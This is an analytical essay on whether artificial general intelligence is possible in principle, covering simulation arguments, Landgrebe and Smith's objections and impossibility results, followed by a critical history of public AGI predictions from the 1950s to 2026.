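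Step 2 is a form of the **Church-Turing-Deutsch principle**. It is easy to confuse with the Church-Turing thesis of 1936, the thesis that a simple machine described by Alan Turing can do any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. That thesis doesn't cover brains, since thinking may not consist of following such rules. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, points out that a conclusion about brains needs a much stronger claim about physics. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls drawing such a conclusion from the thesis alone the "Church-Turing fallacy".

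The physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger claim, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He meant that the computer could be programmed so that no experiment on inputs and outputs would distinguish it from the original system. An ordinary digital computer can't do this in classical physics, where a quantity such as position varies continuously and so has more possible values than there are finite inputs to a computer. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that known physics is compatible with such a computer perfectly simulating every real finite system.

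AGI would probably not need a quantum computer, though. Deutsch's machine can compute the same functions of whole numbers as an ordinary computer, but is faster at some tasks. The simulation need not be perfect either. *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* (Nielsen, 2015) restates the principle so that it requires only approximation to any chosen degree. Brains keep working while heat jostles their molecules, so a simulation with errors smaller than those disturbances should think about as well as the original. Its thoughts would soon diverge from those of the person it was modelled on, much as a weather simulation departs from the actual weather after a couple of weeks but still produces realistic weather.

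One might object to step 3 that a simulation is not the real thing. Rapaport (2022) acknowledges in *Will AI Succeed?* that a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, but adds that a computer programmed to write music in the style of Bach really does write music, whether or not the music is any good. Cognitive work is like music because its products are answers, plans and proofs. The brain also doesn't have to be a computer for a computer to simulate it, just as a computer can work out a planet's orbit even though the planet computes nothing.

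A more radical objection is that consciousness does something in the brain that computation cannot do. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that if consciousness has real power over the physical world, then no system that only computes can have all the causal powers of a conscious person. The paper treats computation as an observer's description of a physical process, and says that a description cannot cause anything. But a running computer is a physical object, and it can move a robot's arm or print a proof. If consciousness affects neurons in a regular way that a computer can calculate, a simulation would include those effects on behaviour. The objection therefore also needs the premise that the effects are not computable, and the paper claims only that the causal power of consciousness is "at least possible". It also sets a higher bar for AGI, the full replication of human intelligence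 in every domain of human life, and accepts that computers can do a growing range of tasks very well.

### Three objections from Landgrebe and Smith

Landgrebe and Smith reject the argument from simulation without appealing to anything non-physical. They first object that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture. They are right, and Deutsch never presented it as a theorem. He gave it the same status as the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute because the principle does not specify how to measure energy. Such a principle is instead refuted if a well-tested theory contradicts it. Deutsch also accepted that there is nothing paradoxical about a physical system that computes what no Turing machine can, so whether any such system exists is an empirical question.

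This objection does bear on possibility in principle, because it means step 2 could be false. How much it weakens the argument depends on where the principle is most doubtful. When Nielsen wrote, nobody had derived the principle from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knew how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. His examples of hard cases are evaporating black holes and singularities, where space and time break down. The argument for AGI needs the principle to hold only for the brain, which is warm, wet tissue at ordinary pressure. Penrose would deny even that, based on his conjecture about quantum processes in the brain. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that he and most researchers in the quantum theory of computation did not find such proposals plausible. Landgrebe and Smith reply that physics gives good models of little besides artificial or idealised settings, so confidence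 about the brain is partly an extrapolation from simpler systems. That is a reason for some doubt, but not evidence that the brain is an exception.

Their second objection is that nobody could **obtain the equations and the starting state**. In quantum mechanics, an isolated system changes over a time t according to

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energy of the system and all the interactions in it, and ħ is a constant of nature. To use this formula for a brain, a programmer would need H and the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy. A crude description with one byte per particle would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives. The full quantum state is far worse. For only 300 particles with two possible states each, an ordinary computer would in general have to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers,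 or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

These figures make a particle-by-particle simulation hopeless with any foreseeable technology, but Landgrebe and Smith accept that this is a limit in practice. Quantum theory also sets a limit in principle, because it prevents anyone from fully measuring the unknown state of a particular system. Nobody could therefore copy a particular person's brain exactly, down to its quantum state. AGI does not require such a copy. Any state in which a brain works normally would do, and so would a much coarser description, if one is good enough. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who concludes that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. He also borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, that a balloonist does not need to know the motion of every atom in the hot air. Whether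 thinking can be described that coarsely is unknown.

Third, they object that even an exact simulation of one brain would **not be a predictive model of an open world**. It would follow one path of a non-ergodic system, like a single player in the coin-toss gamble, and could not forecast what the world will do next. A living person can't do that either, and a simulation that receives sights and sounds as the person does should cope with surprises just as well. No definition of AGI discussed so far requires it to predict the future of its surroundings, so the objection does not show that AGI is impossible in principle. In practice, a simulated brain would need connections to the world, and perhaps a body.

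### The weaker argument from evolution

The weaker version of the argument starts from the fact that human beings are physical systems with general intelligence, produced by evolution, which is a physical process. The laws of nature therefore allow such systems and at least one process that makes them where none existed before. This version doesn't depend on any claim about simulation.

This argument is very hard to reject without holding that the mind is non-physical, as René Descartes did. Landgrebe and Smith accept its premises. So did Searle, the inventor of the Chinese Room, who agreed that human bodies and brains are machines. But he denied that running a program could be enough for understanding, which he thought depends on particular biological "causal powers". As Rapaport complains, Searle identifies these powers only as the ones that produce perception, understanding and so on,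 so an engineer has no way to check whether a computer lacks them.

The weaker argument also counters the claim that nobody can build what nobody can model, because evolution produced the brain without a model of it. Rapaport describes a critic of Charles Darwin who tried to ridicule the theory by summarizing it as the view that, to make a perfect machine, "it is not requisite to know how to make it". The philosopher Daniel Dennett later accepted the summary as accurate. Training a neural network resembles evolution in this respect, because engineers choose a procedure for making improvements and often don't understand the result.

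But the weaker conclusion is also less useful. It leaves open whether a digital computer can have general intelligence, or whether that requires something much more like living tissue. It also gives little indication of how hard general intelligence is to produce. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce people, and their existence does not show that this was a likely outcome. Anyone who asks how likely it was must come from a planet where intelligence evolved, so people would find that it had evolved on theirs even if it almost never does.

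Deutsch has tried to draw a stronger conclusion from evolution. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he argued that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, so the information for achieving it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He inferred that the answer "cannot be all that difficult". The inference is weak because a one-line correction can fix a broken program only when the rest of the program already exists, and engineers do not start with anything equivalent to an ape's brain. The argument also assumes that apes have no general intelligence at all, which many people who study them would dispute.

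### Some things really are impossible

If AGI is possible, it isn't because everything is. "Nothing is impossible" may be good encouragement, but as a statement of fact it is false, and the clearest counterexample comes from computer science. The **halting problem** is to write one program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that nobody can solve it. In outline:

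1. Suppose that a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it runs H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H's answer is that D will stop, D runs forever. If H's answer is that D will run forever, D stops.
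4. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

No amount of money, time or ingenuity will change this. Not every case is hard, since programmers can easily see that many programs stop. The result does not show that people can do something machines cannot, because nobody has shown that a person can solve the problem for every program.

A perpetual motion machine is impossible for a different reason. It would put out more energy than it takes in, which violates the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested principles in physics. The idea isn't contradictory, but such a machine could become possible only if physicists turned out to be wrong about that principle. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to perpetual motion, and Rapaport answers that the cases differ because no established law rules out AGI. Another difference is that general intelligence already exists in eight billion people,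 while nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine.

Perfect chess illustrates a third kind of difficulty. A simple program could in theory play perfectly by examining every possible game, but it would need more time and space than the universe has. Rapaport therefore calls perfect chess mathematically possible but practically intractable. Computers still play far better than any human, using methods that are very good but not perfect. He suspects that full human cognition is at least as complex as chess. If so, engineers might at best achieve a close approximation of it. That could well be enough for AGI, which only has to match people.

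### Could anyone prove that thinking is not computable?

The halting problem is also Rapaport's model for what a real impossibility proof would look like. A working program shows that something is computable, but a list of failed programs cannot show that it is not. *Will AI Succeed?* concludes that the only convincing argument against the computability of cognition would be a logical or mathematical proof, typically one that derives a contradiction from the assumption that a program exists. People have offered such proofs, including J. R. Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem, but none has won the general acceptance that Turing's has. Rapaport allows one possible exception, phenomenal consciousness, or what experiences feel like. He thinks it might turn out to be a feature of how brains are built rather than an essential part of cognition.

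Rapaport is right about the burden of proof, but his argument supports less than it seems to. He points out that "cognition" is an informal notion, and that nobody can prove a mathematical theorem about something that isn't exactly defined. If so, we should expect no accepted proof whether or not cognition is computable, so the lack of one is only weak evidence. A critic would first have to define some part of cognition exactly, and then prove that no program could do it. Even then, mathematics might not be enough. If experiments supported a physical theory in which the brain's behaviour depends on a function that no Turing machine can compute, that would be good evidence against computability.

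But no such proof can exist for tasks of limited length. Any function with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program could contain a table of the right outputs. A table of good replies to every 1,000-character message in a 30-symbol alphabet would have 30¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷. A program containing this table exists as a mathematical object, but nobody could ever write it down. This result is stronger than Rapaport's but much less encouraging, because it shows that proving a task computable may not give an engineer any practical way to do it.

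Rapaport concludes that there is no reason to believe that AI will not succeed. By "succeed" he means showing that cognition is computable, and he accepts that this may prove too hard for human beings, or that the time and money may run out. Those are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build AGI. The lack of an impossibility proof is an argument only against giving AGI a probability of zero.

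### What the laws of nature do not forbid

Deutsch makes a more careful claim than "nothing is impossible". In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that any physical change anyone might want to bring about is either forbidden by the laws of nature or "achievable, given the right knowledge". His example is a simple fusion reactor, which nobody could build when he wrote, although physicists were confident that no law of nature forbade it.

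His argument relies on the idea that every regularity in nature has an explanation. If people could never achieve some change, whatever they knew, that would be a regularity. The laws of nature would then explain it, which means they would forbid the change.

Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposed rebuilding fundamental physics on this division between possible and impossible changes. In this theory, a task is possible if there is no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately and reliably something could perform it. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) states that there is "no third option" besides possible and impossible. However, *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) notes that a possible task may never occur.

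The claim about knowledge makes two large assumptions. The first is that people, or their successors, can acquire whatever knowledge a task requires. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected the universe to be "queerer than we *can* suppose", and if he was right, some things that the laws of nature permit may never be done because no mind will work out how. Deutsch would say that such a limit must follow from a law of nature, but he has not derived from known physics that no such limit exists. The second assumption, which matters whenever anyone applies the claim, is that we know what the laws forbid. Deutsch is a fallibilist and believes that even our best theories may be false. Barnum (2012), in his review of *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues that this view undermines some of Deutsch's more confident statements about quantum theory. It should also make people cautious about declaring that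 a particular machine is permitted.

A common complaint is that the claim is empty. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* acknowledges that "People can solve a problem if they know how to solve it" sounds like a tautology, but replies that the claim has content because it denies that there are any barriers to knowledge other than the laws of physics. That is a disputable claim about the world, but it is little help in deciding what to build, because it doesn't identify the missing knowledge or a way to get it. It is also hard to test, because if a project failed for a thousand years, Deutsch could still say that people lacked the right knowledge.

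Deutsch applies the division to changes made "in a given time with given resources". So "build AGI", "build AGI by 2030" and "build AGI by 2030 for less than a trillion dollars" are three different tasks. The first may be possible while the laws of nature rule out the other two, for instance because the necessary experiments or computations take too long. The possibility of AGI therefore doesn't imply that it will arrive within a few years.

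### The method, the cost and the date

A theorem about neural networks illustrates how a machine can be possible without anyone knowing a **method** for making it. Let f be any continuous function on a closed and bounded set K, and let ε be any positive number, however small. Then there is a network g, with a single hidden layer between its inputs and its outputs, for which

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

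In other words, a large enough network can match f as closely as anyone likes. Enthusiasts sometimes take this to mean that a network can learn anything people do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows the networks are flexible enough. But they reply that it does not show that training on a finite amount of data will ever find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function on a fixed domain, while human life keeps changing. Their first point is correct. The second is weaker, because one can treat a person's whole history as part of the input, though the network may then have to be absurdly large.

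The computing power required is just as uncertain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* separates whether a computer could simulate the brain in principle from whether it could do so on hardware that people can build, and calls both questions unresolved. The second depends heavily on how detailed the simulation must be. If simulating the firing of neurons is enough, it would take far less computing power than if individual molecules matter. A system that does not imitate the brain at all might need even less, or might never work.

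Even if AGI is possible, we can infer little about when it will arrive, as Deutsch's own views show. In the Oxford Martin School essay he wrote that AGI "must be possible" and also that the field had made no progress whatever in sixty years. According to a summary of a later talk, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI*, he called AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent. His theory doesn't support "inevitable", since people might lose interest, ban the research or die out first. He sees so little progress because he defines AGI as a program that can create new explanations, and he doesn't count better AI of other kinds as a step towards it. In 2012 he thought that only one idea might be missing, though it would have to be one of the best anyone had ever had. The laws of physics allow someone to have such an idea next year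 or in five hundred years.

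## The record of public predictions since the 1950s

For about seventy years, people have predicted when AGI would arrive or denied that it ever would. Many of the predicted dates have passed. Enthusiasts also like to cite older cases from outside AI in which an eminent scientist said something couldn't be done shortly before somebody did it.

### Famous denials

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor. Rutherford was right that firing protons at atoms, the method he was discussing, was a very poor and inefficient way of producing energy, but he was wrong to extend that judgement to atomic power in general. Reactors use neutrons, which enter a nucleus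 easily because they have no electric charge, and each uranium nucleus that splits releases more of them.

Wilbur Wright told an audience in Paris in 1908 that in 1901, after a disappointing season with gliders, he had said to his brother Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. His remark was private, and it was about when people would fly rather than whether they could.

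According to the physicist Leo Szilard's later account, Fermi said early in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". When asked what he meant, he said 10%. Some people retell the story as if Fermi had called the reaction impossible. A 10% forecast gets a poor Brier score of 0.81 when the event happens, but one such miss does not show that Fermi was badly calibrated.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who in 1945 proposed relaying radio around the world by satellite, turned such cases into a rule. He wrote that an eminent but elderly scientist is nearly always right to call something possible, but "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. Rutherford, Wright and Fermi were all old enough for the rule, since Clarke counted physicists as elderly after thirty, but only Rutherford came close to calling something impossible.

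"Very probably" is a claim about how often such denials are wrong, and anecdotes cannot support it, because people rarely retell the correct ones. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines. It has been right for 250 years, and nobody finds that a good story. The selection can be written as a formula. Let r be the share of denials that turn out wrong, a the chance that people retell a wrong one, and b the chance that they retell a right one. Then

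share of retold denials that are wrong = ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose that only 5% of scientists' claims that something can't be done are wrong, and that people retell 20% of the wrong claims but only 0.1% of the correct ones. About 91% of the retold claims will then be wrong. A collection of such stories therefore looks much the same whether scientists are usually right or usually wrong when they make these claims.

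The anecdotes do show that experts can badly misjudge their own fields, which is a good reason not to treat an expert's denial as proof. Clarke's rule also hardly applies to many AI sceptics, who dispute when AGI will arrive rather than whether it is possible. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) quotes the rule and jokes that he should perhaps be wary of it, but he thinks AGI is possible in principle and just much further away than other commentators believe.

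### The first forecasts about AI

In a talk in November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four forecasts for the next ten years. He published the talk with his colleague Allen Newell in 1958. None of the forecasts had come true by 1967, but some did later.

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997 | 30 years |
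| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra in 1996; AI systems disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in 2026 | 29 or 59 years, depending on what counts as important |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date; in the 1990s some listeners mistook a program's imitations of Bach for real Bach | Perhaps 30 years |
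| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Has not happened | Still open |

Simon predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took about forty. He and many other early researchers also wrongly believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intelligence, but Deep Blue played better than any person and could do nothing else.

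Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of these early forecasts to their original texts and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. His best-known example is Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because the same passage describes jobs that people would keep, including some manual work and face-to-face services.

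This defence only partly succeeds. Simon argued from comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the jobs in which their disadvantage is smallest, even if machines could do those jobs too. So he was not predicting HLMI, which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people. But he wrongly predicted that machines would be technically able to do all human work by 1980.

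Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was optimistic but more guarded in 1961, when he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this prediction almost impossible to prove wrong. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, writing that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is about thirty years, that forecast failed in the 1990s.

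The forecast most often attributed to Minsky may not be his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach was careless with other facts in the article. He misspelled the name of the robot it was about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed the robot could work alone on the moon for months, when it could barely navigate a straight corridor. However, Muehlhauser could not find the rebuttal, and Minsky's later account of his views in 1970 may not be accurate either. The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, and his 1967 statement is a better example of the same optimism.

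In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would start designing better machines in 1978 and set off an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected a machine far surpassing any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years. He deserves credit for stating his uncertainty, but his ranges were too narrow, and he moved the date later as it approached.

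Other well-informed people expected much less of the same machines. In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that heuristic programming, which relies on rules of thumb, would make remarkable advances in the next ten or twenty years. But he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, said he was no expert on computers. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered bets on what the computers of the day might eventually do. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait, and neither Minsky nor the AI pioneer John McCarthy persuaded him.

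A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. Only 27% said within twenty years, and 42% said more than fifty. So the whole profession did not share the founders' optimism, and the evidence did not require it, since Shannon knew the evidence as well as they did. By the definition used here, Simon's ten-year forecasts were hype rather than reasonable misses.

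Muehlhauser tried to work out whether he would have been taken in himself. He guesses that he might well have been after fewer than fifteen hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than forty hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits that nobody can test this guess, because he already knew what had happened.

### The early sceptics

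The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial early criticism, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, with the RAND Corporation in 1965. AI programs of the time followed explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus argued that people depend on abilities that such rules don't capture, such as sensing which features of a situation matter before examining them one by one, or understanding an ambiguous sentence from its context. He thought researchers were mistaking success on simple problems for the first step towards intelligence.

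Dreyfus was mostly right about the AI programs of the 1960s. In the 1970s researchers found that methods which worked on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones, and many gave up on general problem solvers. Histories of AI differ on how good his criticism was. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor, because he doubted that a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger would have much of value to say about AI. But after reading the original, he judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly replied to Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did.

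Chess is the usual example of an error by Dreyfus. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. He protested, fairly, that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. But he also contrasted human players, who "zero in" on a promising part of the board, with programs that count out possible moves, and he wrongly doubted that counting out would get a program very far. Deep Blue later counted out some 200 million positions per second and beat the world champion.

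Dreyfus's prediction about language was the more important failure. Like Rutherford, he had good reasons to doubt one method but worded his claim to cover every method. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when, as Muehlhauser shows from other passages, he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. Language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous sentences well, so the claim as he often worded it was false. The narrower claim, that explicit rules would not be enough, has held up much better.

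Shannon avoided that mistake in 1961. He observed that computers were bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight, and suggested that such problems might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had an easily described job. This describes a neural network reasonably well, although engineers now simulate such networks on fairly conventional chips. Shannon also expected the design to be very hard to invent.

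People could be right about the timing without good arguments. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube published a book against AI that relied heavily on Gödel's theorem. He seems to have argued that machine learning is impossible while admitting that some programs had already learned to play checkers. Anyone who trusted him would have had more accurate expectations for the next two decades than someone who trusted Simon. This doesn't vindicate his reasoning, because it would have implied the same thing about the 2020s.

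In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British research council that funded it. He saw value in automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the general-purpose robots and problem solvers that were supposed to connect the two. His main objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 30 options at every step, there are 27,000 possible sequences of three steps and about 590 trillion sequences of ten, so a method that succeeds on a toy problem can be hopeless on a real one. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, but restored the funding in the 1980s.

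Lighthill described the methods of 1973 accurately. Combinatorial explosion does defeat programs that search blindly, but later programs learned which options to examine. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, used neural networks to choose a few promising moves in a game with far more possibilities than chess. His objection therefore justified low expectations for existing programs, but not for general methods that nobody had developed yet.

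### How often was AI over-hyped?

In his review, Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. This only partly supports the common argument that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has gone through several cycles of hype. Brooks, for example, wrote in 2017 that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s and, in his opinion, again then.

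During the AI boom of the 1980s, companies bought expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow task. One of them, which configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Some of the commercial promises were wild, but few concerned general intelligence. In the collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used, only three published between 1971 and 1992 concerned human-level AI, and all three were extrapolations from computer power that had little to do with expert systems.

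The term "AI winter", meaning a collapse of interest and funding, comes from a panel discussion in 1984, near the peak of the boom, at which senior AI scientists warned their colleagues not to let expectations run too high. Minsky was among those who said that real advances still needed breakthroughs. The history therefore contains one clear episode of experts over-predicting human-level AI and a later one of businesses overselling narrow tools, which is weak evidence for a law about cycles.

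### The dataset of 95 predictions

The best-known systematic study is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers searched the literature since 1950 for them and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint when a predictor gave a range, and the stated year when a predictor gave it a 50% probability. For vaguer wording, such as "during this century", he judged from context whether the phrase meant a range or a deadline.

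Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the joke is unfair. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) classed as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed.

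The comparison between experts and non-experts rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. The 62 predictions with that entry were treated as the expert predictions. Experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, and several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

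Armstrong sorted the predictions again by what the people who made them actually did. The table shows how many of each group's predictions fell in each of two ranges.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who had chosen to work on AGI gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, though the samples are small. This difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. Sarma and colleagues' RAND review still repeated the original finding in 2026, ten years after Grace corrected it, as evidence about the reliability of experts.

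The comparison with failed predictions has another weakness. By 2012, only predictions whose dates had passed could have failed, so the 15 failures were bound to be mostly short-range forecasts made long before. Their horizons resembled those of recent forecasts, but this is weak evidence that the recent forecasts share their errors. The paper's simplest result still holds. Predictions made at about the same time often differed by fifty years, so many of them must be far wrong, regardless of who made them.

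The research group AI Impacts later cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results and statements that were not about general AI, and by adding some missing predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* has 65 entries instead of 95. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, which was the median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶). This fits Muehlhauser's view that the early period was unusual. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that a larger early survey was not especially optimistic, so the six may reflect who published forecasts more than what researchers believed.

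Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned data came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. For this reason, he avoided drawing strong conclusions from the pattern.

### Three recent commitments

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", which set a deadline of September 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata's yearly review of such statements, marked the forecast "false in the relevant sense". Amodei did not say which code he meant, so the verdict depends on what is counted. A count of all the lines written in the world would be easy to inflate, since a trivial script can produce millions of them. jessicata preferred to count the code that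 large technology companies adopt, and thought AI's share of it was below 90%. Readers proposed other interpretations, such as economically useful code or the code at Anthropic itself, and one linked to an analysis which found that the forecast had failed even at Anthropic.

Amodei was right about the direction but too early on any sensible reading. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, a prediction many people would have dismissed as a sales pitch in early 2025. His miss fits a pattern Todd found in company leaders' statements over the 18 months to October 2026. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long as predicted, compared with four times for Simon's chess prediction.

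The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, took more care over their wording. In a bet dated 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins. The tasks are:

1. Follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters.
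2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
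10. Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Judges whom both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the outcome, and they may count a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks, so it must be able to produce work worthy of at least one of the three great prizes. Both men agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The standard is demanding, since most people could not do tasks 7 to 9.

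Marcus has staked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. In an ordinary bet at those odds, Brundage would expect to gain only if his chance of winning were above 10/11, or about 91%. But both have promised to donate their own stake to charity whoever wins, so the result only decides who chooses the charities, and the odds are weaker evidence of their beliefs than they seem. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 54 participants together gave Marcus an 83% chance in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

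The bet is still open, and no judge has ruled. Marcus (2026), who is a party to the bet, wrote in September in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The review of 2025 predictions found that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, and one reader thought a recent model could probably pass the coding one. The result depends heavily on how strictly words like "reliably" and "almost any" are read. The tenth task, for example, requires success on 20 papers out of 20, so impressive results on some proofs would not be enough. Marcus did well with a related forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

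Marcus's earlier and more famous claim is harder to grade because he gave no date and no measurement for testing it. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022, he argued that making neural networks bigger would not give them reliable reasoning or an understanding of what they read, and that progress required combining them with the older, symbolic kind of AI.

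The title was wrong if it meant that progress in deep learning was about to stall. ChatGPT appeared eight months later, in late 2022, and systems built on deep learning have since solved research problems in mathematics. Several of the essay's complaints were accurate, though, and the title has held up so far if it meant that such systems would keep making things up. Marcus still put this first when he listed their weaknesses in September 2026. His call for hybrids has been partly borne out. Many current systems let a neural network run ordinary programs or check its proofs with symbolic software, but the networks have also improved enormously on their own.

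The same looseness helps optimists. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus points out that the date has been pushed back two years, much as I. J. Good's was in the 1960s. But even people who follow AI closely have recently underestimated its progress. One researcher published forecasts for 2026 in January and found about a month later that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

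### Who gains from a forecast

Companies have reasons to encourage high expectations. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and Marcus argues that Musk's predictions are so regularly too optimistic because they raise the price of his shares. Patrick Winston, who led AI research at MIT, recalled in 1982 that researchers, too, had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money was scarce.

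Critics also have something to gain, since a well-known expert who calls a popular technology a failure gets invitations, readers and book sales that a more moderate one does not. Marcus has written several books on the subject and publishes a newsletter with a large following. Neither he nor Musk is necessarily insincere, since people with strong opinions tend to choose work in which those opinions are useful.

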